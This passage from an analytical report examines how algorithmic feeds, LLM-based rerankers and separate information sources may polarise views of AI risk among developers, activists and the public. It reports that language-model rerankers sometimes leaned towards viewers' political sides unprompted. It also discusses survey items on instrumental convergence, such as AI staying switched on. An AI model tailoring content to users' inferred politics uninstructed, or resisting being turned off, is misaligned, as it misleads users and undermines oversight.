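| Have a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follow a conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithmic feed on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, roughly enough to take someone from the middle of the group to the 55th percentile. Switching it off moved people by only about 0.02. About three times as many participants started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one, so a small sample does not explain why switching it off had so little effect. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

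Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the accounts that people follow:

1. The algorithm changes what users see. Compared with the chronological feed, it showed conservative posts about 20% more often and posts from political activists 27% more often, and it showed posts from news organisations 58% less often.
2. Users follow some of the accounts they discover this way. Of the people who switched the algorithm on, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.
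3. New follows change the chronological feed too, because it consists of posts from followed accounts. The chronological feeds of people who had switched on contained 9 percentage points more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had not.
4. Long-term users of the algorithm have already been through these steps. When they switch it off, they still follow the same accounts, so they go on seeing much of what influenced them and have little reason to change their minds.

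Meta's experiment tested only the effect of removing the algorithmic feed for some existing users of platforms where it was standard. If the explanation is right, the null result on Facebook and Instagram matches the null result on X, and neither shows that the algorithm had no effect when people first encountered it. The explanation would also fit a 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook altogether became less polarised. Leaving the platform removes the followed accounts as well as the algorithm.

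The results also conflict less than they seem to, because both teams measured affective polarisation and neither found a change. On X, the opinions that changed were about particular policies and events.

The explanation still has a gap, because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The two results come from different people, and those who started on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were slightly older, more often had a college education and used X more for news. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but they acknowledge that an unmeasured one, such as a desire for control, could also account for it. The figures on follows among chronological users come from only 556 people. Lasting follows are a plausible cause with some direct evidence, but the study does not prove that they are the whole cause.

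### When a language model selects the content

Language models now also select what people read and watch, and two papers from 2026 give conflicting evidence on whether this narrows the range of what people see.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed a trial with 37,561 readers who searched The Washington Post's website in the autumn of 2024. Everyone got the usual list of articles, and some also got an AI-written answer above it, with links to up to five articles. Compared with readers who got only the list, those who also got the answer took in 69% more information on the most widely read quarter of topics, so they had more in common with each other. They also covered a wider range, equivalent to 5.6 topics per reader instead of 4.6.

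This result depends on counting an answer as consumed once it appears on the screen. If we count only articles that people opened, widely read topics reached 35.1% of readers with AI answers and 36.9% of those without, so the gain disappears. The answers also drew on a single newspaper's archive, and the trial did not measure what readers believed.

In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked three language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to reorder YouTube's suggestions to suit the viewing histories of real users. The main analysis covered right-leaning histories. In pairs where only one video matched the viewer's politics, YouTube ranked that video higher about half the time, as expected by chance. The models ranked it higher 59% to 71% of the time.

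A simpler program that only compared the texts of videos did so 69% of the time, so the narrowing comes from matching people's histories, not from language models in particular. But language models can follow instructions, and when Ghasemian and colleagues told them to broaden the range of views and demote extreme or conspiratorial material, their figure fell by 13 to 24 percentage points. This removed most of the models' gain in relevance, though they still did at least as well as YouTube's order. No viewers saw the reordered lists, so this is evidence only about exposure.

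The Post's AI answered readers' questions from a shared archive, while the YouTube rerankers were designed to match each person's past. An AI assistant that remembers its user's earlier conversations could do either, depending on its instructions. If a developer and an activist both ask about the same safety test, they might get similar accounts from an assistant that only answers the question, but different accounts from one that tailors its answer to what each has liked before.

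The models also sometimes relied on the viewer's politics without being told to. In tests with artificial viewing histories, they mostly followed the topic when it was abortion or immigration, but leaned towards the viewer's political side when it was elections. Ghasemian and colleagues attribute this to election videos touching on many other subjects, which makes the topic a weaker signal. AI news also covers many subjects, including jobs, war, schools and energy, so a personalising model might sort it by the reader's apparent political side too, though this is a guess because the researchers did not test AI news.

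### What carries over to AI risk

A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no experiment that varied people's exposure to AI news over time and then measured their beliefs about AI risk, though one may have appeared elsewhere. Experimenters have shown people a few headlines about existential risk (the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future), but this doesn't test the effect of following a news feed.

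The nearest match was *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of people who attended a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard University. Their median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. This suggests that some people's views of AI risk can change a lot in one evening. But the audience had chosen to attend, and its initial estimate was already high. People may also have given the answer they thought was expected, and the survey can't show how months of reading would affect beliefs.

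People who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less. That fits the political experiments, in which opinions on current events shifted but party loyalty did not. Many users have no settled opinion on AI risk and no party line to follow, so a feed might influence their views on it more than their views on gun control. Developers, officials and campaigners who work on AI have usually thought about it for longer, which suggests that a change in their feeds would influence them less.

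A feed can change people's beliefs without widening the gap between groups. X's algorithm raised the conservative share of the political content it showed to both Democrats and other users. If everyone had responded equally, average opinion would have shifted but the gap between the groups would have stayed the same. Instead, Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for most of the shift, while Democrats' views barely changed, although the sample was too small to be sure. Separate feeds would divide developers from activists only if the feeds carried different messages about AI or the two groups responded differently to the same message.

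Professionals also choose many of their sources themselves, and experiments that alter a feed's ranking provide little evidence about those choices. For example, a change to X's algorithm would not alter the policy newsletter that an official reads for work.

The role of followed accounts may apply to AI professionals better than any other finding from these experiments. Suppose an AI engineer discovers a commentator through X's algorithm, follows the account and later subscribes to the commentator's newsletter. The engineer could then leave X and still read the commentator. A set of sources that looks entirely self-chosen can therefore include an algorithm's earlier suggestions. This would be hard to detect in a survey, because professionals might truthfully answer that they had picked every source themselves.

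Average effects are also a poor guide to decisions made by a small group. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations across millions of voters could matter in a close election. But a rule on AI may depend on a few dozen officials and company representatives, and we can infer almost nothing from the average about whether any one of them has changed their mind.

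## Why can careful reasoners who read different sources end up further apart?

People who reason without error can still move apart if each sees only a one-sided sample of the evidence. Sharing their evidence can close that kind of gap, but it may not help groups that distrust each other's evidence or interpret the same evidence through different background beliefs. Most of the support for these points comes from mathematics and simulations, so they are possible explanations for the divide between developers and activists but have not been shown to be the actual causes.

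### Ten test results and two feeds

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for changing a probability when new evidence arrives. A person starts with a prior, the probability they give a claim before seeing the evidence. They then estimate how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and divide that by how likely it would be if the claim were false. The further this ratio is from 1, the further the new probability, called the posterior, should be from the prior.

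Suppose two groups both think there is a 10% chance that some danger from AI is real. Researchers run ten tests for it. Each test has a 60% chance of an alarming result if the danger is real and a 40% chance if it is not, so one test is weak evidence. Five results are alarming and five are reassuring.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, where a probability of 10% is 1 to 9. An alarming result is 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't (0.6 ÷ 0.4), so it multiplies the odds by 1.5. A reassuring result divides them by 1.5.

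The first group's feed contains four alarming results and one reassuring one. The reassuring result cancels one of the alarming ones, so the group multiplies its odds by 1.5 three times. The odds become 1/9 × 1.5³ = 0.375, a probability of about 27%. The second group's feed contains the other five results, one alarming and four reassuring. Its odds become 1/9 ÷ 1.5³ = 0.033, or about 3%. The first group now thinks the danger is more than eight times as likely as the second group does, although every result either group read was accurate. If they pool all ten results, the alarming and reassuring ones cancel, and both groups return to 10%.

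Both groups treated their five results as if someone had picked them at random. A reader who knows that a feed is selective should instead ask how likely that feed was to show this mix. Suppose the first group knows that there were ten tests, and that its feed prints four alarming results and one reassuring one whenever it can find them. This is possible whenever four to nine of the ten results are alarming. The chance of that is about 94% if the danger is real and 62% if it is not, a ratio of only about 1.5. The group should therefore raise its estimate from 10% to about 14%, not 27%. If the second group knew that its feed favored reassuring results in the same way, it should lower its estimate to about 7%, and the gap between the groups would shrink from 24 percentage points to about 8.

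Correcting for a selective feed requires knowing how it selects, and the same five results can justify quite different conclusions.

| What the first group believes about its feed | Where it should end up |
|---|---|
| It picked five of the ten results at random | 27% |
| It prints four alarming results and one reassuring one whenever it can | 14% |
| It prints every alarming result and just one reassuring one | 5% |

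A reader who is too suspicious of a feed can end up as far off as one who is too trusting. In the last row, the group overcorrects by inferring that all five results it did not see were reassuring, when one was alarming.

*Learning from Shared News* (Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti, 2022) shows that small errors of this kind can have large effects. In its model, people get news from friends, some of whom share selectively. Everyone knows this and updates by Bayes' rule, but beliefs can still diverge if people slightly misjudge how selective their friends are and the information is poor enough. This can happen without fake news or media bias, and Bowen and colleagues find that abundant information can push people to opposite extremes.

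That last finding can arise because errors in the odds compound. If a reader misjudges each batch of news in a way that multiplies their odds by 1.1, and nothing corrects the error, 50 batches will raise a 10% probability to about 93%. Someone who follows AI closely through one feed they slightly misunderstand could therefore be more wrong than someone who barely follows it.

### When exchanging conclusions is enough

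The two groups might not need to swap test results. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence. Common knowledge is a demanding condition because both people must know the fact, each must know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

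Aumann illustrates the idea with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start by believing every possible bias is equally likely. Each tosses the coin once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. The person who got heads now puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the other puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

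The groups in the example could do the same. If each knew how the tests worked and that the other had read a different five results, it could infer four alarming results from an estimate of 27%, or four reassuring ones from an estimate of 3%. Both groups would then return to 10% without exchanging documents.

Agreeing is harder when people don't know how much evidence is behind each other's estimates. In Aumann's second version, each person makes four tosses, but neither knows how many the other made. Three heads out of four also gives an estimate of 2/3, so neither can infer the other's tosses from that number, and each may reasonably give more weight to their own. They would have to keep exchanging revised estimates, which the theorem implies would eventually match.

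Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Suppose someone draws one of four cards, A, B, C or D, at random, and two people must give the probability that it is A or D. Ann learns only whether the card is among the first two or the last two. Ben learns only whether it is D. The card is A. Ann says 1/2, and Ben, who can rule out only D, says 1/3. Each could have worked out the other's answer before hearing it. But Ben can't rule out C, and if the card were C, Ann would not know whether Ben's answer was 1/3 or 1. The estimates are therefore not common knowledge, so they can differ.

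Saying the numbers aloud changes this. Once Ben has publicly said 1/3, both know that both know the card is not D. If Ann then still says 1/2, Ben can rule out C as well, because with C she would now say 0. Ben moves to 1/2 and they agree. (The cards are a retelling of an abstract example in Aumann's paper, with the announcements added.)

The proof is short. If Ann's estimate is common knowledge between her and Ben, it must be the same in every situation consistent with their common knowledge. Averaging over those situations then shows that her estimate equals the probability of the event given their common knowledge alone. The same is true of Ben's estimate, so the two estimates must be equal.

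Separate feeds break the common knowledge condition most directly. Activists may never hear what engineers at an AI company privately estimate, or may hear only a caricature of it. Even an accurate report doesn't create common knowledge if the engineers don't know the activists have received it. Aumann adds that when two people tell each other their posteriors, the posteriors become common knowledge only if the two trust each other.

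Feeds undermine the common prior less directly. A prior comes before all the evidence, so no feed can alter it, but in practice feeds can have much the same effect as different priors. This is because people tend to remember their opinions for longer than the articles that produced them. An official who has read one newsletter for years may be unable to say which findings an opinion rests on, and so cannot pool those findings with anyone else's.

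The theorem also assumes that each person knows the other updates their beliefs correctly. Aumann acknowledged that people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily" about probabilities, and suggested that each may attribute systematic biases to the other. A campaigner who thinks engineers' salaries bias their judgement has little reason to change her own estimate after hearing theirs.

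### When disagreement becomes a reason for distrust

In *Scientific Polarization* (2017), O'Connor and Weatherall modelled what happens when people trust evidence less the more they disagree with its source. They simulated communities of two to 20 agents (software stand-ins for scientists) who choose between two actions. Action A succeeds half the time. Action B succeeds slightly more often, but the agents know only that its success rate is either slightly higher or slightly lower than A's.

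Each agent starts with a random credence, or degree of belief, that B is better. Agents with a credence above 0.5 try B a fixed number of times and report the results to everyone. The rest choose A, which teaches them nothing new because they already know how often it succeeds. If all the agents trust one another fully, they always reach a consensus, usually the correct one.

O'Connor and Weatherall then made agents treat one another's reports as uncertain. Each agent updates by Jeffrey's rule, which extends Bayesian updating to evidence that may not be genuine:

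P_f(H) = P_i(H | E) × P_f(E) + P_i(H | not E) × P_f(not E)

The subscripts i and f stand for initial and final, before and after the listener takes the report into account.

- H is the hypothesis that B is better, and E is the evidence that another agent reports.
- P_f(H) is the listener's final credence in H.
- P_i(H | E) is the credence the listener would have in H if certain that E had occurred, and P_i(H | not E) is the credence if certain that it had not.
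- P_f(E) is how strongly the listener believes, after hearing the report, that E really occurred. P_f(not E) is 1 minus that number.

A second formula sets the amount of trust:

P_f(E) = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P_i(E))

P_i(E) is the probability the listener would have given to that evidence before hearing the report. The distance d is the difference between the two agents' credences in H, and the multiplier m sets how quickly trust falls as d grows. If the two agents agree exactly, d is 0, P_f(E) is 1, and the listener accepts the report in full. Once d × m reaches 1, P_f(E) falls to P_i(E), so the listener ignores the report and keeps the same credence in H.

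O'Connor and Weatherall give an example in which one agent starts with a credence of 0.6 and another with 0.3. The first tries B ten times, succeeds seven times, and rises to 0.88. The sceptic would have risen to about 0.68 with full trust, but rises only to 0.45 when m is 2. Both moved towards the truth, yet the gap between them grew from 0.3 to 0.43, so the sceptic will discount the next report more heavily. If the believer reaches 0.95 while the sceptic is still at 0.45, the gap (d) is 0.5, d × m is 1, and the sceptic stops learning from the believer. Sceptics below 0.5 don't try B themselves, so if everyone who tries it is that far away, nothing will change their minds.

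The community then settles into two camps, one almost certain that B is better and the other still choosing A. Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, 50% of simulations ended this way, 40% ended in agreement on the truth and 10% in agreement on the wrong answer. They warn against taking these percentages seriously, because they depend heavily on the choice of settings. The more robust finding is that as m rises, camps become more common and more agents end up wrong.

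With milder distrust (m = 1), stable camps are impossible, but consensus took two to three times as long as with full trust. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) also found that discounting neighbours' evidence delayed convergence to the truth in variations on this model.

All of the agents in O'Connor and Weatherall's simulations received all of the data, and they still split into opposing groups. This is a mathematical version of Nguyen's distinction between bubbles and echo chambers. Pooling the evidence closes the gap between 27% and 3%, but it doesn't help once an agent has stopped believing the other side's reports. Separate feeds could still start the process by pushing two groups' estimates far enough apart that they begin to distrust each other.

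In a harsher version of the model, agents treat a distant agent's report as evidence that the opposite is true. Sceptics then become more sceptical with every favourable result, and their credence falls below 0.01. O'Connor and Weatherall compare this with a study in which American conservatives became more doubtful about climate change after learning of the scientific consensus. But such backfire effects seem uncommon. *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, by Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, cites research suggesting that corrections do not usually strengthen false beliefs. The version in which people merely ignore distant sources is therefore more plausible.

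These agents may not count as careful reasoners. O'Connor and Weatherall call the trust rule justifiable but stop short of calling it rational. An agent's final opinion under the rule depends on the order in which the evidence arrives, which would not happen with ordinary Bayesian updating.

Distrust also leads agents astray in the model because every agent reports honestly. Tobacco companies set up a research committee in 1954 that selectively shared misleading results, and scientists were better off discounting them. An activist who discounts an AI company's safety claims might be dismissing honest evidence, as agents in the model do, or guarding against the kind of selective reporting the tobacco committee practiced. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest judging sources by whether their results persistently differ from most others, not by whether their opinions do.

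O'Connor and Weatherall's main real case is the dispute over whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Doctors on both sides treat patients and read the same articles, but one side regards the other as quacks, and the other suspects it of serving industry. The case fits the model but doesn't test it, since they chose it to illustrate the pattern. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) reviews experiments on several models of group learning and mentions none that tested the model's trust rule on people.

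### Why the same evidence can move people in opposite directions

Shared evidence can fail to unite people even when they trust it, because they may disagree about a fact needed to interpret it. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, describe two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both can see that White is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing White and concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Jones is playing White and concludes the opposite. Neither has reasoned badly, because what the board shows about the players depends on who is playing White.

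Jern and colleagues worked out when the same evidence can move two people's beliefs in opposite directions, even if they agree on how the evidence arises. If the evidence depends only on the hypothesis, their beliefs must move in the same direction. This is the case for the ten AI tests. Both groups know the 60% and 40% figures, so no single result could raise one group's estimate and lower the other's. Beliefs can move in opposite directions when another factor also affects the evidence and the two people start with different beliefs about that factor.

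A medical example shows that the people don't even need to disagree about how reliable the evidence is. A patient has one of four diseases, two of class L and two of class Y. A test names the right disease 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Two doctors have different expectations:

| | L1 | L2 | Y2 | Y1 | Chance of class Y before the tests | Chance of class Y after the tests |
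|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 5% | 30% | 25% | 40% | 65% | 82% |
| Doctor B | 40% | 25% | 30% | 5% | 35% | 18% |

One test comes back as L1 and another as Y1, and they can't both be right. Doctor A thinks L1 is very unlikely, so dismisses that result as an error and accepts the other. Doctor B does the reverse. Both become more confident in the view they started with, as Bayes' rule requires.

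In a study by Scott Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a breakdown that engineers had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents became more certain that it was not. Jern and colleagues suggest one possible explanation: supporters may have expected breakdowns in any plant and looked at whether the safeguards worked, while opponents may have expected a safe plant to have no breakdowns.

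News about AI can often lead people to opposite conclusions, depending on what they already assume. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns could reassure someone who judges a company by whether it catches its failures, and alarm someone who thinks a safe technology would not produce such failures. Sending both people the same report would not settle their disagreement, but discussing what a trustworthy company's record should look like might help.

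Jern and colleagues tested the medical case on 417 people recruited online. When participants first had to say which test was more likely to be right, 43% became more certain in the condition where Bayes' rule implied they should, compared with 22% in a control condition. When they did not have to say, they most often became less certain. People's beliefs about the diseases therefore affected how they responded, but many did not follow Bayes' rule.

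Gelpí and colleagues repeated the experiment with 314 American adults and got a similar pattern, 45% against about 31%, but on average the first group's certainty did not rise detectably more than the control group's. The answers fit a model of people who consider only two possibilities at a time better than they fit a model of ideal Bayesians. Ordinary mental limits may therefore keep people closer together than perfect reasoning would in such cases. In a second study of 1,206 people, telling some participants that one answer would raise their taxes had no significant effect on how they revised their beliefs, although an invented tax is a weak substitute for a real stake such as a career or a political identity.

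Explaining lasting divisions this way also faces a theoretical objection. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, points out that standard Bayesian assumptions make predictable polarisation irrational, whatever people already believe and whomever they trust. A Bayesian who expects next month's reading to raise their estimate should raise it today. An activist who knows a newsletter will be alarming should therefore discount much of the alarm in advance. The objection doesn't apply to the doctors, because neither could know beforehand what the tests would show. Dorst thinks predictable polarisation can be rational, but has to give up the standard assumptions to argue for it.

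Nielsen and Stewart show in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that ideally rational people can polarise even when they share an endless stream of evidence.

### The case for some separation

If everyone reads the same sources, everyone can be misled at once. The philosopher Kevin Zollman argued this in his 2007 paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, using the same choice between actions A and B but with agents who trust one another fully. He compared a complete network, in which every agent sees everyone's results, with sparser ones such as a ring, in which each agent sees only two neighbours' results. The complete network reached agreement faster, but the ring was more likely to agree on the truth.

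This happens because B sometimes does badly by chance. In a complete network, every agent sees the unlucky results immediately, and all may switch to A. If they do, nobody tries B again, so nobody discovers the mistake. In a ring, only a few agents see the unlucky results. Others keep trying B, and their better results eventually spread.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman had given action B a success rate of 50.1%, against 50% for action A. With ten agents who each made 1,000 attempts a round, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when B succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. Sparse communication helped only when the group was small, each batch of data was small, or the two actions were hard to tell apart.

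In groups of 100 agents, with B at 50.1%, the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the complete network took 20. The ring found the truth in every simulation, and the complete network found it in 99.12% of them. Rosenstock and colleagues also think there are better ways to keep a group from settling too early, which don't involve hiding results from anyone. Some researchers can keep testing an unpopular option, and a community can require more data before accepting a conclusion.

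Zollman's recent position is close to theirs. In his 2025 review, he writes that the value of diverse opinions depends critically on how difficult the problem is, and that some ways of preserving diversity slow learning and may polarise communities.

It is unclear which side of this line AI risk falls on. Ambiguous safety tests and the small number of laboratories that can study unreleased models make learning hard, which favours some independence. But many people work on the subject, and governments may have to decide long before a slow network would reach an answer. Unlike people with fully separate feeds, the agents in Zollman's ring are all connected, if only through intermediaries, so a good result in one part of the ring can eventually reach every other part. Two communities with no links between them, or with links that neither trusts, would have the disadvantages of separation without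 this benefit.

Experiments on people give the general idea some support. Zollman's review describes several in which participants in a network searched for the best solution among many. Groups sometimes performed better when participants could see less of one another's work, because they tried more varied solutions. These tasks differed from the choice between A and B, so the experiments do not confirm the figures from the simulations.

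Dense networks can also mislead people who see one another's conclusions but not the evidence behind them. In the standard example, people take turns privately drawing three marbles from a bag, then announcing whether they think it holds more red or more blue. If the first three people say red and the fourth draws two blue and one red, the first announcement alone offsets that draw. The fourth person therefore sensibly says red too, and nobody later in the line learns about the blue marbles. Groups in laboratory versions of this task waste information in roughly this way. In *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019), participants who guessed later learned less well in denser networks.

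Researchers have recently run similar tests on groups of AI agents, with mixed results. *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) found that fully connected and hierarchical groups gained the most accuracy, while sparse groups and rings improved more gradually. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), where agents wrote research proposals, dense communication encouraged premature consensus, and isolating subgroups kept their ideas more varied with little loss of quality. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on groups of humans and AI, traces many disputes about good and bad networks to whether a task benefits from exploring alternatives or agreeing quickly. That explanation fits both results. Finding out what could go wrong with AI is closer to the first kind of task, and agreeing on a rule is closer to the second.

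## How far apart are the groups' views of AI risk, and does information explain the gap?

AI experts and AI company staff expect much more from AI than the American public does, but they don't necessarily think it is safe. Having different information plausibly explains a good part of the gap in expected progress. It explains less of the disagreement about the risk of catastrophe among people who have studied the question, since their estimates stayed far apart even after weeks of hearing each other's arguments.

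### Who expects AI to do good

Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, compares what AI experts and US adults expect over the next 20 years. The table also includes figures on jobs and the economy from the same index, as reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *A 50-Point Gap*.

| Expect AI to have a positive effect on... | AI experts | US adults | Gap in points |
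|---|---|---|---|
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 |
| The economy | 69% | 21% | 48 |
| Medical care | 84% | 44% | 40 |
| School education | 61% | 24% | 37 |

Few people in either group expected AI to improve elections, news or personal relationships.

The answers predate the index and match those in Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, for which Pew surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts that summer and autumn. Pew counted people as experts if they lived in the United States and had written for or presented at AI conferences, so the group includes academics as well as company researchers. There is no complete list of AI experts to sample from, so the expert results describe only those who replied.

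Public opinion has hardly changed since. In June 2026, 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9% were more excited than concerned, compared with 50% and 10% a year earlier (Pew Research Center, 2026).

Some of this gap may reflect the groups' different circumstances rather than disagreement about AI. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 76% of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of adults. A conference speaker whose skills are in demand and a call centre worker could answer differently and both be right about their own prospects.

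Experts can also be poorly informed about the public. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that nearly 80% of experts thought Americans interacted with AI at least several times a day. Only 27% of adults said they did. The true figure may lie between the two, because people do not always notice when they are using AI.

### Who expects a catastrophe

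Someone can expect AI to cure diseases and also think it might kill everyone, so their optimism about medical care is weak evidence of how they view existential risk. In a 2023 survey quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher numbers.

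Surveys about priorities show less of a divide. A July 2023 poll found that 70% of US voters thought reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reported a separate survey in which 77% of AI experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These questions are too different for a direct comparison, but in both surveys most respondents took severe AI risks seriously. Pew Research Center (2025) found that experts and the public were about equally worried that the government would do too little to regulate AI.

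Members of the public who say they are worried about AI are often worried about risks that developers' safety tests don't measure, so citing test results doesn't address those fears. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans by Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, 64% feared job losses and 56% feared that people would come to depend on AI for their thinking. In a poll reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 69% expected AI to weaken bonds between people.

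Estimates of catastrophe also depend on the wording of the question. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that you know has a star on one face and may have stars on three others. You could reasonably answer one in six if asked how confident you are that a star will come up, but you might answer four in six if asked whether a star *could* come up. Two people with identical knowledge of AI could give very different probabilities of doom for the same reason.

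### What company staff see first

The observation gap is the difference between what AI company staff see in unreleased models and what outsiders can see. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) illustrates it with two imagined people. One is a mid-career manager who uses AI as a search engine and an email editor, and doesn't understand the hype. The other is an Anthropic employee who watches new models improve all day and discusses them with like-minded friends at night. The large AI companies work with models weeks before the public gets them, and see early training data on future models months in advance.

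In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), reports scores from an internal test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. An unreleased model scored 62.8%, while two models already known by name, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, scored 54.8% and 50.3%. Outsiders know the scores because Anthropic published them, but they could not try the unreleased model themselves.

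Staff also see AI at work on a scale that few other people do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that evidence from inside the companies is needed. That may well be true, but outsiders must then rely on a company that benefits when people believe its products are powerful.

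### Similar views of the present, different views of 2030

The best evidence on how much this experience matters comes from two surveys that Anthropic ran in August 2026, one of 10,980 US adults and one of 1,334 of its own staff. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. On average, employed adults said AI could do 28% of their own work by then, and staff said 75%.

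The methods may exaggerate the difference a little. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, the public could answer "don't know" while staff could only skip a question. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. Counting them would have lowered the 39% to between 31% and 34%. The public respondents also came from an online panel that people sign up for, so the survey missed anyone who does not use the internet.

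The questions about people's own work do not measure disagreement in the same way, because the jobs differ. A programmer who expects AI to do three-quarters of a programmer's work does not necessarily disagree with a nurse who expects it to do a quarter of a nurse's work.

Yet staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do. Anthropic listed eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, and asked both groups when AI could do each as well as a skilled professional. If access to unreleased models were the main cause of the gap, staff should have rated today's AI much higher than the public did.

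The observation gap may still matter for how people see the pace of AI progress. Staff may have answered with released models in mind, and they may differ from other people in having watched one model replace another at close range. Two people can agree on how good AI is today even if only one of them has a vivid sense of how fast it got there. Staff also report getting more out of AI. Among staff, 59% said that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of adults who use AI at work.

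Sacher and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. The researchers infer that the groups share a theory of the labour market but have had different experiences of what AI can do.

If experience drives expectations, the public's expectations should move closer to the staff's as people get access to better models. A repeat survey of 7,613 adults in late September is weak evidence of this. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%, the largest change on any question. In the weeks between the surveys, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon posted the resignation thread mentioned earlier, which warned that AI could end humanity. But five points is only about a tenth of the gap, and without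 a comparison group there is no way to tell whether news, new models or chance caused the rise.

Other evidence is less favourable to the idea. According to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, Anthropic found that Claude users had "strikingly consistent" expectations of the pace of progress, whatever their experience or profession. If hands-on use alone raised expectations, the more experienced users should have expected faster progress. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) discusses a nine-country survey in which 37% of Britons used a chatbot weekly, compared with 65% of Spaniards. Since British media cover AI heavily, Dessewffy thinks Britons are sceptical rather than ignorant.

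Anthropic's staff are also an unusual group, because people who already expect AI to transform the world have more reason to apply there. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a company that built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity and is now public and worth $1 trillion. Employees who own shares gain if investors expect rapid progress, which gives them a reason to believe in it. Financial interest doesn't explain their warnings as well. VandeHei and Allen report that Coxon accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", and that Anthropic's head of alignment science, who still works there, put the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade at over 10%.

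Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and may have had much of this concern before joining. Separating what staff learn at work from what they already believed would require surveying the same people before they joined and again a year later. The August surveys instead compared different people at a single time.

### Do the people who worry least know the least?

Field's survey tests whether information explains the gap among experts. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 took part. Participants needed some postgraduate experience in machine learning or a published paper. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

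Participants rated how well they knew four ideas from the safety literature. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Although most participants knew basic machine learning well, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name.

Participants who knew the safety literature tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it.

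The correlations are too weak for information to explain much of the gap. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view.

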